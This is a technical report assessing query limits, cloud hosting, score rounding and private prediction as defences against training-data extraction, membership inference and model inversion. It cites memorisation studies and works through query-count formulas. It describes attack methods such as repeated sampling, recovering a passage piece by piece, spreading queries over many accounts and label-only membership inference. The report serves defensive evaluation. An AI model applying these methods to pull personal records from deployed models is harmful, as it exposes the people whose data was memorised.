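# Deployment-side defences against training-data extraction from machine learning models

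## What training-data extraction is, and what a deployment can restrict

A machine learning model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well on a large set of examples. The weights mostly encode general patterns, such as the grammar of a language or the usual shape of a face, but they also store some particular training examples in a form that someone can recover from the model. This is called memorisation. Training-data extraction is getting the model to reproduce those examples, word for word or nearly so. The extracted material may be a stranger's phone number, a line from a medical record or several pages of a copyrighted novel.

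An organisation concerned about training-data extraction can change how it trains the model or restrict what outsiders may do with the finished one. Security guidance often mentions three such restrictions: query limits, which cap the number or rate of requests a user may send; keeping the model off users' phones and computers; and hosting it in the cloud, so that users reach it only over a network. All three make the model harder to copy, but it is much less clear whether they also protect the training data.

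### How models come to memorise

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on data that included 800 sentences containing an email address or a phone number, such as a notice telling readers where to send feedback. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. They then gave each model a sentence up to the point where the private value begins, and counted a success when the right value appeared in the output. Some values had occurred once in the fine-tuning data, others up to 50 times. Under ordinary training, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B completed at least half of the records that had occurred ten times. Gemma-3-1B reached that rate only for records that had occurred 50 times. The test assumes that the attacker already has the surrounding sentence, which makes extraction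 easier. This is plausible, since someone looking for a person's number may well have a copy of the letter with the number blacked out.

An attacker can also extract training data without seeking anything specific. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent the same nearly empty input 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of company mail in the model's training data. The researchers counted only addresses they could find in that data. This check is necessary because a model asked for an email address almost always produces one in the right format, whether or not it is real. Commercial models also leak training data. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers found memorised personal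 information in 16.9% of the attack outputs they tested.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) identifies duplication in the training data, model size and length of training as the key drivers of memorisation. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the memorisation rate rises nearly log-linearly with model size, which means it increases by a roughly fixed amount each time the model doubles in size. Rates also differ widely between model families, and OLMo3 memorises less than its predecessor OLMo2 at the same sizes.

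The number of times a passage is repeated in the training data also doesn't determine whether a model will reproduce it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports recovering from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the usernames of six people in a chat log that appeared in exactly one training document. (Text from one document may still occur many times, and some of the random-looking strings recovered in the study occurred between 10 and 311 times within a single document.) *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines a sample of 1,767 outputs that the open model Comma produced without any prompt, each containing a passage of at least 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) copied from the training data. The opening of the copied passage occurred a hundred times or more in that data for 40% of these outputs, and only once for 18%.

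One theory explains why models memorise rare records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) says that a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but a model trained on the same data without that example probably would not. Real datasets have a long tail of unusual cases, many of which occur only once. If a photo collection contains only one picture of a rare dog breed, the model can learn the breed only from that picture, and an algorithm that ignores such pictures loses accuracy on similar cases it meets later. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic version of the argument, in which an algorithm must memorise isolated examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

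This result is about labels, so it does not by itself show that a language model must store a phone number, which does not help it predict anything else. Extending the result to that case relies on the survey's explicit assumption that the algorithm cannot reliably tell unusual but informative examples from noise. If that is true, the algorithm will tend to store both.

The total amount a model memorises is hard to estimate. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. It also notes that a valid extraction proves memorisation but a failed attempt proves little, which matters when judging any defence. After a failed attempt, the material may still be in the weights, and a better method might extract it.

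### Neighbouring attacks and their victims

Writers often confuse extraction with related attacks such as membership inference and model inversion. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering its content. It harms the person the record describes when membership itself is sensitive. For example, if a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a man's record was in the training data reveals his diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs typical or particular training inputs, such as a face, from a model's answers or weights. It also harms people in the data, though the attacker may obtain only a likeness and no actual record. Extraction threatens these people too, as well as the owners of copyrighted or confidential text.

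Model stealing, which means copying a model's weights or behaviour, has a different victim, the company that paid for the training. It need not reveal any training records. But someone who steals the weights, rather than imitating the model's behaviour, can then try to extract training data from them for as long as they like.

What this report calls model stealing is listed as "Extract AI Model" in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, and as "model extraction" in other catalogues. A control "against extraction" may therefore be unrelated to training data. Evidence about one attack also does not carry over to another. Noor and colleagues found that strong statistical signs of memorisation, the kind membership inference relies on, did not necessarily identify the private values that the models later produced.

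### The ladder of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read answers. White-box access also gives them the weights and every internal value. There are several levels of access in between, and services offer different combinations of them.

| Access | What it gives an attacker | What the provider can still restrict |
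| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | One text or label per query | Number and rate of queries; content of answers |
| Answer with scores | A measure of how sure the model is | The above, and the precision of the scores |
| Control over sampling | Many different answers to one input | The above, and the settings on offer |
| Fine-tuning service | A variant of the model shaped by the attacker's own examples | The above, and which examples to accept |
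| Full weights | Unlimited private use and every internal value | Nothing, once the copy is out |

A classifier may return a confidence score with its label, such as 97%. A language model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step, and some services disclose these probabilities. They show an attacker how likely the model is to produce a memorised passage, even when the passage does not appear in the answer.

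The sampling method also affects what can be extracted. A model can always choose the likeliest next token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. A passage that greedy decoding never produces may appear in one random draw out of a hundred. Most tests of memorisation have used greedy decoding or a single query, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that such settings may not reflect real deployment. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* states that research relying on greedy decoding misses large amounts of extraction. An attacker who sees only text, not probabilities, can therefore partly compensate by sending many queries. The number needed depends on how likely the passage is to appear in each draw.

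A fine-tuning service lets customers submit examples and rent the resulting variant of the model. Providers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and MITRE lists fine-tuning as one way to remove that training. MITRE is describing attackers who hold the weights, but a fine-tuning service gives customers some of the same ability without access to the weights.

A query limit narrows every grade of access except the last, the full weights. Users keep the same kind of access but can make less use of it. Keeping the model off devices and hosting it in the cloud both restrict access to the full weights, and they are nearly the same decision, though a deployment can do one without the other. A hospital may run a model on a server in its own basement, which is neither a user's device nor the cloud. A company may host a model while also publishing its weights for download, in which case the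 hosting protects nothing. The query limit depends on the other two measures, because if the model is on a user's phone, the software enforcing the limit runs on a device the user controls.

### What the official catalogues recommend

MITRE recommends all three measures. In its data file of July 2026, it advises operators to "Limit the number and rate of requests that users can submit", per user, key or device, and to watch for people who spread their requests over several accounts. MITRE links this measure to membership inference, inversion and model stealing through a query interface, but not to "LLM Data Leakage", the entry on prompts that induce a language model to reveal sensitive information, which lists training data as a possible source of the leak. For that attack, MITRE lists other countermeasures, including filters that check a model's output for personal data. It also acknowledges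 that query limits may fail against "attacks that require few requests or are performed against an offline model".

The companion entry on distribution reads, "Consider serving models in the cloud to reduce the level of access". The threats it lists include full access to the model, white-box attacks that fool a model with doctored inputs, theft of intellectual property and tampering with a model inside a repackaged app. It lists no attacks on training data. Since full access is the highest level of access, one can argue that restricting it also protects training data, but the catalogue does not make that argument. The references field is empty in both entries.

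The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange, lists training-data extraction, inversion and membership inference among the attacks that a rate limit should hinder. It adds that the measure "slows down attacks rather than preventing them outright", and gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which would take about 167 hours at one per minute.

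But the rough figures on the same page weaken the example for training-data extraction. OWASP estimates that inversion without knowledge of the model takes thousands of queries, while attempts to extract sensitive training data may take only dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs and often work with standard ones prepared in advance. At one query per minute, a hundred inputs take an hour and forty minutes. A cap should be more effective against copying a large part of a training set.

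OWASP also advises hiding or rounding confidence scores to counter inversion, membership inference, model stealing and evasion (fooling a model into a wrong decision), but does not mention extraction of training text as a target of this measure. It acknowledges that the measure does not fully stop membership inference that uses labels alone, and advises testing the reduction in risk instead of assuming it. OWASP cites no experiments on training data for either of the two controls. Its references are standards, an article on rate-limiting algorithms and a guide to denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a service with requests.

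RAND, the American policy research institute, gives the plainest version of the advice on devices in a table of controls for model weights: "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices". The table lists this control against model theft or copying and supply-chain attacks. It lists inversion and membership inference beside only one control, which combines encryption of the weights with differential privacy during training. The table gives a one-line rationale for each control and cites no tests.

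The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) matches MITRE's countermeasures with what it calls empirical validation, meaning use in industry. It recommends restricting queries to counter denial of service and excessive probing, and the validation it gives is a reference to Microsoft's Azure ML product. A vendor's offering a feature is some evidence that the feature is practicable, but not that it prevents training-data extraction. The recommendations may still be sound, but they rest on reasoning about access, which is mostly left implicit for training-data extraction.

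### Measures on the training side

Query limits and hosting restrict who can query a model, but they leave the memorised record in its weights, so they must keep working for as long as anyone runs the model. Training-side measures change what the model stores, which also helps if the weights leak, but a developer usually has to apply them before or during training.

The simplest defence is to remove duplicates from the training data. This should help a good deal because repetition strongly increases memorisation, but it does not protect passages that occur only once. Academic work has also challenged the idea that exact duplication is the only cause of memorisation. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), simpler and more predictable text is easier to memorise however often it appears.

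Differential privacy is more ambitious. It places a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change what a computation reveals. Let M be a training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of models that might result. Then M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means that less can leak, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips the influence of each example at every training step and then adds random noise.

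Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone, then clipping with noise. With clipping alone, records had to occur more often before the models leaked them. LLaMA-3.2-1B completed half the records at fifty occurrences instead of ten, and Gemma-2-2B did so at twenty. With noise added, at ε = 5, they extracted nothing from any of the four models using either greedy decoding or repeated sampling, even for values that occurred fifty times. This somewhat reduced the models' performance on their ordinary tasks, by an amount that varied from model to model.

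The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. At ε = 5 the factor e^ε is about 148, and the bound covers only one record at a time. For a phone number that occurs in fifty records, the corresponding ε is 250, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice. The zero was observed with particular attacks on models of one or two billion weights, and a stronger attack could in principle find a nonzero result.

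## Theory: how many queries extraction takes

A query limit protects a passage only if extracting it takes more queries than the limit allows. Depending on the passage, extraction may take a single query or several billion, and there are theoretical methods for calculating the number. The oldest result concerns databases, where an attacker asks for statistics and uses them to reconstruct the individual records.

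### Reconstructing a database from its answers

*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) considers a database that stores one secret bit about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. Users can name any group of people and ask how many of them have the disease. The database answers with a count that is within E of the true one.

If an attacker asks about every possible group and then finds a list of n bits that fits every answer to within E, the list is wrong about at most 4E people. One of those groups consists of the people who have the disease but are healthy according to the list. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count on the list is zero. Both are within E of the answer the attacker received, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the list marks at most 2E healthy people as ill.

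Asking about every group takes 2^n queries, which is impractical for a real database, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a version that needs far fewer. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) reports that about n log² n queries are enough if the error is below the order of √n. For 10,000 people, ignoring constant factors, this means about 1.8 million queries and errors smaller than about 100. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) says the theorem "sounded the death knell" for the methods statistical agencies typically used.

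A query cap helps in this setting. A count over 10,000 people has only 10,001 possible values, so each answer carries at most about 13.3 bits of information, and recovering 10,000 arbitrary bits takes at least about 750 answers. With too few answers, many different databases fit equally well. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) also stresses this limit on reconstruction.

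Some of this carries over to trained models. Many slightly inaccurate answers can together reveal what no single answer does, so adding a little noise to each is not enough if the number of answers is unlimited. The attacker may also already know part of each record. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) analyses attackers who know, for example, everyone's age and postal code and want only the sensitive attribute. Similarly, the attacker in Noor and colleagues' test had the sentence around a phone number.

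The query counts for databases do not apply to models, because a database computes its answers from the records themselves, while a model computes them from its weights, which keep little of most records. No number of queries can recover what the weights do not contain. But if a model has memorised a record, one answer may contain all of it, whereas the answer to a counting query reveals at most a few bits. For language models, researchers therefore calculate the number of queries separately for each passage.

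### Repeating a query until the passage appears

Suppose an attacker has the text that comes just before a secret. They send it to a model that draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Let q be the chance that one answer continues with the memorised passage exactly. The chance that it does not is 1 − q, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

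1 − (1 − q)^n

and an attacker who wants to succeed with probability p needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

queries. The average number of tries until the first success is 1/q.

The table applies the formula to a service that allows each account 100 queries a day.

| Chance per query (q) | Queries for 99% success | Time from one account | Time from 50 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 1 | One query | One query |
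| 16.2% | 27 | Under a day | Under a day |
| 0.1% | About 4,600 | 46 days | 22 hours |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 126 years | 2.5 years |

A daily allowance is a much weaker defence than a fixed total. If the service allowed 100 queries altogether, the attacker would have a 9.5% chance of getting the passage in the third row. With 100 queries a day, that chance rises towards 100% as the attacker keeps querying.

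*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to measure memorisation. It calls a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries with the passage's true opening have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. The older test, which checks a single greedy completion, is the special case where n and p are both 1.

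Someone who holds the model can measure q by running the whole passage through it once, instead of querying it thousands of times. They read off the probability of each correct token given the tokens before it, and multiply these probabilities together. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by drawing 1,000 outputs from Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, has since adopted the measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* applies the same formula to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

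The 16.2% in the table comes from a passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on Pythia 12B. Each of the first 36 tokens of the continuation was the model's most likely token, but the 37th was its second most likely. Greedy decoding therefore produced the wrong token at that point and did not return to the passage. Random sampling sometimes picked the right token there and then completed the passage, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

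Hayes and colleagues tested whether a model will produce almost anything if someone asks often enough. They compared 10,000 passages of Enron email, which Pythia 2.8B had trained on, with 10,000 emails from a spam collection, which it had not. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 queries per passage, 4.4% of the training passages were extractable but only 0.3% of the unseen ones, so most of the matches must come from memorisation.

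Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could choose an acceptable n and enforce it by limiting query rates. They do not recommend a value, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for someone's phone number.

### A guarantee measured in bits

The value of q depends on the decoding settings, which many services let users change, so an attacker might find settings that work much better than the ones tested. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) therefore defines a guarantee that covers every setting. A service is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected collection of text if extracting any passage of at least l tokens from it takes at least 2^b tries on average. Cryptographers rate the strength of ciphers similarly, and each additional bit doubles the minimum average number of tries.

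The guarantee depends only on the protected passage that is easiest to extract. If q* is the chance that the best possible query extracts that passage, then b = −log₂ q*. If the model always completes one passage, b is zero for the whole collection, however safe the others are.

An attacker who learns from earlier answers does no better than one who repeats the best query. Whatever the attacker has learned, their next query cannot have a higher chance of success than q*, the best query's chance. The chance of at least one success in n queries is therefore at most 1 − (1 − q*)^n.

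To estimate q*, Liu and colleagues use the rank of each correct token in the model's list of likely next tokens. If the correct token has rank r, then r tokens, including itself, are at least as likely as it is. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the correct token's probability is at most 1/r. This remains true when the attacker changes the temperature, which makes the choice more or less random, or cuts off the list below a certain rank. Multiplying over the whole passage gives

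q ≤ (1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/r_l)

If 20 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and the other 30 rank second, the bound is 2^−30, or about one in a billion. An attacker could reach this bound only by knowing every rank in advance and adjusting the settings at each token, so the estimate is cautious for a given prompt.

The guarantee is less conservative about the prompt. Liu and colleagues take the ranks from the true preceding text, so the guarantee holds only if no other prompt ranks the correct tokens much higher. They tested this on 200 Enron passages with a fine-tuned GPT-2. Optimised prompts barely did better than the true 50-token opening, even though finding them took hundreds of times as many queries. This is reassuring, but it is one experiment on a small model.

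The guarantee also weakens if the attacker would accept any protected passage. Suppose each of M protected passages has a chance of at most 2^−b of appearing in an answer. The chance that at least one appears is then at most M × 2^−b, so the guarantee falls from b bits to b − log₂ M. With a 30-bit guarantee, an attacker needs about a billion queries to extract a particular passage. If the attacker would accept any of a million passages, the guarantee falls to about 10 bits, or about 1,000 queries.

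This calculation is a worst case because it assumes that one query can be the best query for all million passages at once. The opening of one email is usually a poor prompt for another. An attacker who has a million openings and tries them one by one still has a one-in-a-billion chance each time. The loss is more realistic for attacks that don't use a particular opening, such as the nearly empty input that researchers sent to GPT-J-6B.

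### Why differential privacy does not settle the question

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell whether a record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that a model with a small ε can still reproduce the record.

Let p₀ be the chance of producing a passage without access to a model trained on it, and p₁ the chance with access. Liu and colleagues cite a bound from Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*:

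p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

This limits how much training on the passage can increase the chance, but p₁ can still be large if p₀ is already large. Using a slightly tighter version of the bound with δ = 0, Liu and colleagues show that the limit on extraction is weaker than the limit on telling datasets apart whenever p₀ exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1). This threshold is about 24% at ε = 1 and never reaches one third.

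A comparison of two upper limits does not show that any model leaks, but an example is easy to find. A model trained without a certain company's emails is perfectly private with respect to them, yet it may still complete the confidentiality notice at the bottom of each one because other companies use the same wording. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different measure, which neither implies differential privacy nor follows from it.

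Differential privacy does limit the extraction of secrets that are hard to guess. Someone guessing a random ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. At ε = 5, the bound multiplies this by 148, giving about one in 67 million, plus δ. In practice δ may be the larger term. If it is one in a million, the bound is no better than that. This fits Noor and colleagues' failure to extract any private values at the same ε.

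Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails with differential privacy. This made extraction harder, but lowering ε further helped little, especially for passages of only ten tokens. They also found text that took few queries to extract even from models that had not trained on it. A small ε can reassure a person worried about a private number, but not a publisher worried about a famous passage, because the publisher cares about p₁ itself, regardless of p₀.

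### Adding noise to every answer

An ordinary query cap limits an attacker's chances only if someone has measured q for the passages that matter. Privacy-preserving prediction doesn't need this measurement, because it adds randomness to each answer to give a mathematical guarantee for a limited number of answers. In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) require the full record of questions and answers to satisfy differential privacy, whatever the user asks and even if each question depends on earlier answers. The model can be ordinary because users never see its weights.

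Their basic method splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. When a user asks for a label, all the models vote, and the service picks a label at random, strongly favouring those with more votes. Each record can influence only one model and therefore only one vote. If hundreds of models agree, changing one vote hardly affects the answer.

Each answer still reveals a little. If one answer has a privacy cost of ε₀ = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 100 for 1,000 answers. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total in exchange for a small δ, because the losses from different answers partly cancel out. For k answers, the total is

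ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)

With k = 1,000 and δ = one in a million, this comes to 16.6 + 10.5, or about 27. A tighter formula in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) gives about 22.

None of these totals is useful. At ε = 27, a record can change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 500 billion. To keep the total at 1 over 1,000 answers, each answer's ε must be a little under 0.006, which requires much more randomness. The cap is now part of a real guarantee, but the provider has to either limit users to few answers or give inaccurate ones.

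Van der Maaten and Hannun measured this trade-off at a total ε of 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with δ at zero, voting was more accurate than the alternatives for small numbers of answers, but a model trained with differential privacy did better beyond about 80. Such a model can also give unlimited answers without further privacy loss. With δ at one in 100,000, private training was at least as good for any number of answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, private training overtook voting after about five answers, but accuracy was poor with either method. Even at ε = 5, the best private model fell at least 30% short of the ordinary one, which classified 86.6% of the photographs correctly.

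With more training data, a provider can answer more queries privately. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), known methods need training data in proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so twice as much data supports four times as many answers. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) proves that an interface giving unlimited private answers from a fixed training set needs as much data as private training does, so a provider cannot avoid that data requirement just by hiding the model.

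Language models make the problem harder because every token is a separate answer. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tests a scheme that randomises each token of a medical answer, and caps the answer's length because the total privacy loss is the loss per token times the number of tokens. A 500-token reply would use half of the 1,000 answers in the example above.

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, use the randomness that language models already have. Their method, PMixED, fine-tunes several models on separate parts of the private data. For each token, it picks some of these models at random, mixes their probabilities with a public model's until the result is close enough to the public model's, and draws the token from the average. At ε = 8, PMixED outperformed private training on two large datasets. But the provider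 must fix the number of tokens in advance. Once the service has generated that many, it must either stop answering or accept a weaker privacy guarantee with each further token (*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, 2024).

A larger allowance also makes the private data less useful. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, tested PMixED with GPT-2 and about 2,000 Wikipedia articles standing in for private data. With an allowance of 100 tokens, it kept at most 56% of the improvement that the private data would otherwise have brought. With a million tokens it kept at most 3%, because it had to rely almost entirely on the public model. (They used at most 32 models, while Flemings and colleagues used 80, and a larger collection might have done better.)

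Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method kept 98% at every length up to a million tokens. They train 128 variants of GPT-2, each on a different half of the articles, and secretly choose one to answer. All 128 vote on each token, and the service adds noise to the chosen variant's vote only when the others disagree. In one test, all the variants agreed at 83% of positions, so those positions needed no noise. At the strictest setting, an attacker who sees a million tokens can guess whether an article was in the chosen variant's training data with at most 51.08% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

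The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it assumes a particular way of choosing the training data instead of covering the worst case. It also weakens as the model generates more tokens, and eventually gives no protection. By the paper's accounting, the limit on the attacker's accuracy would rise to about 73% after some 480 million tokens, which a popular service could produce quickly.

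More importantly for extraction, the guarantee does not stop the model from emitting memorised text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a secret token and forced every variant whose half of the data contained it to produce it when prompted. With enough noise, an attacker could no longer tell whether the chosen variant had trained on the secret. But the secret appeared in about half of all answers whether or not that variant had trained on it, because half the variants voted for it and the noise made the choice random.

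The secret was a single token, and a longer one would be less likely to be extracted in full because each token would depend on another coin toss. The result also depends on the overlapping halves, because when each record goes to only one model, as in PMixED, at most one model supports a secret that occurs once. The experiment still shows that hiding who was in the data and keeping the text secret are different goals, even when a formal budget limits the number of answers.

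### Which passages a query cap protects

The repeated-query formula assumes that tries are independent, which may not be true. For example, if a service stores its answers and returns the same one each time it receives the same prompt, an attacker gains nothing by repeating that prompt, although changing a word or two may get around this.

An attacker may also be able to recover a passage piece by piece. Suppose a model outputs a 50-token passage with probability 2^−30 per query, which is 2^−6 for each successive run of ten tokens. An attacker who can recognise a correct run can add it to the prompt and move on to the next. This takes 64 tries per run on average, or 320 in total, instead of about a billion. Liu and colleagues' proof still holds, because it counts only answers that contain the whole passage. A provider should therefore set l to the length of the shortest piece worth protecting.

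The attacker also has to work out which output is correct. After 4,600 queries, they may have thousands of different phone numbers, only one of which is right. Hayes and colleagues describe the n outputs as an anonymity set that can conceal the true passage. They also note that the set offers little protection when people can check the candidates by other means, as they often can with phone and credit card numbers.

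The calculation assumes that the attacker knows how the text begins. This is realistic for a published novel, whose first page anyone can get, but few people have the beginning of a stranger's medical record. An attacker without the opening has to guess a prompt that works, so the chance of extraction per query may be far lower than the calculated q. A provider should not rely on this lower chance if former employees, correspondents or the other party to a lawsuit may have a copy of the opening.

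The weakest assumption is that each attacker has only one account. With fifty accounts, an attack that would take 46 days takes 22 hours. The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of queries divided by the number one account can send before the deadline. Formal guarantees have the same problem, because a separate privacy budget for each user protects the data only if users do not share their answers. If they can share, one budget must cover all users together, so a service with a budget of 1,000 answers must stop after 1,000 answers in total.

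Under these assumptions, a cap of N total queries limits the chance of extracting a particular passage to N × q. An account that sends 100 queries a day sends 36,500 in a year, so its chance of success stays below 1% for any passage with a q below about one in 3.65 million. The cap does not protect a passage that the model completes every time.

Measurements by Hayes and colleagues suggest how many passages fall between these extremes. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the 10,000 Enron passages with one query each, while random sampling could extract at most 9.04% with any number of queries. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. A cap on attempts per passage therefore mainly affects the 8% to 13% of passages between the two rates. For the smaller model, sampling needed more than 17 queries per passage to match the greedy rate with a 50% chance of success, and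 more than 169 with near certainty. These ceilings apply to sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens, and an attacker with more control over decoding might extract more.

A cap also slows bulk collection of the easy passages. Greedy decoding found about 130 of them in 10,000 queries, which would take one account 100 days at 100 queries a day. That delay may stop someone from copying a large part of a training set, but it does not help a person whose phone number the model outputs on the first query.

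## Experiments that limit queries or what the model returns

The calculations so far start from the chance that a model will produce a given passage. In laboratory experiments, researchers instead choose what a service returns, such as scores, labels or plain text, and then measure how much an attacker can still learn and how many queries it takes. They rarely impose a query limit. Usually they count the queries a successful attack used, which shows how low a limit would have to be to stop it.

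Before 2025, most of these experiments used classifiers, many of them trained on only a few thousand examples. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain the clearest tests of hiding or rounding confidence scores, which OWASP still recommends.

### Reconstructing faces from confidence scores

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked facial recognition models that return a person's name with a confidence score. The attacker knows the name of someone in the training data and repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the confidence score for that name. The final image can be a recognisable face.

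Online workers tested how recognisable the reconstructed images were by trying to pick the person out of a line-up using only the reconstruction. For the simplest of three models, they were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers almost 95%. The other two models produced worse images, but the workers still did much better than chance.

The content this attack recovers is a likeness of a person rather than a copy of a particular photograph. The attack works because all the training pictures under one name show the same person, so an image that the model strongly associates with the name tends to resemble that person.

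The attacker has to know how changing each pixel affects the score. Someone with the weights can calculate this directly, but someone with only query access has to estimate it, for example by changing one pixel at a time and checking the score. The images had about 10,300 pixels, so this method would take more than 10,000 queries for each round of adjustments, and a strict query limit would make it very slow.

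Rounding the scores also helps, because changing one pixel usually moves the score only slightly. If the service reports 97% before and after, the attacker learns nothing from the change. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding could greatly reduce the attack's effectiveness while hardly affecting ordinary users. But they did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding, for example by making larger changes.

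They also remarked that reconstructing a face would seem impossible if the service returned only a name. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) later introduced an algorithm for this case in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. Hiding the scores completely therefore does not rule out recovering content.

### Disguised scores and label-only attacks

Membership inference, the other main attack on classifiers, also relied on confidence scores at first. A classifier is usually more confident about records it trained on, so an unusually high score suggests that a record was in the training data.

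Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, proposed adding noise to the scores. The provider trains its own version of the attacker's tool, a second classifier that guesses membership from scores. It then looks for a small amount of noise that reduces this tool to random guessing, and adds the noise often enough to mislead attackers while keeping the average distortion within a set budget. The provider doesn't have to retrain the original classifier, and its accuracy stays the same because the noise never changes which label scores highest.

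Because the labels stay the same, an attacker can use them and ignore the scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, did this by sending many altered versions of a record and checking how often the label changed. A model tends to keep its label for a training record even after fairly large alterations, so an attacker can use the label's stability in place of the hidden score.

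The experiments tested both kinds of attack on four datasets, with and without MemGuard. Half of the test records had been in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. MemGuard made no difference to the label-only attack, which used 10,000 queries per record.

| Training data | Attack using scores | Same attack against MemGuard | Attack using labels only | One-query guess |
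| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 73.9% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 67.1% |
| Location (places visited) | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 72.1% |
| Adult (census records) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

For the crude one-query guess in the last column, the attacker submits the record once and assumes it was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. MemGuard appeared to reduce attack accuracy to chance, yet on the Texas data this guess was still right 73.9% of the time. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend using the guess as a check on any defence. If a sophisticated attack does worse than the guess, the defence has probably only hidden the information from that attack.

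The guess also shows how unusual these models were. Its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2

so a result of 73.9% means that the model was about 48 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Few organisations would want to deploy such a model. On the Adult data the gap was only about 17 points, and the label-only attack did no better than the guess. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that all their attacks became less accurate as the training set grew.

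In their tests, only differential privacy and strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely) consistently reduced membership inference. Both made the models less accurate. Weakening differential privacy enough to restore the accuracy raised ε above 100, which made the formal guarantee almost meaningless. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on other data and fine-tune it with differential privacy.

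### From thousands of queries to one

A limit of 100 queries a day would seriously hinder an attacker who needed 10,000 per record, since checking one person would take more than three months, but attackers can manage with fewer. Against a model trained on 2,500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' label-only attack needed about 2,500 queries per photograph to match the best attack that uses scores, which cost about 25 cents at the prices of the time. With fewer than 100 queries, it still beat the one-query guess by four percentage points.

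Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, obtained good results with 131 queries per record. The chance that their attack gave a random training record a higher score than a random outside record was 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. Guessing would give 0.5. The results hardly improved beyond 2,500 queries.

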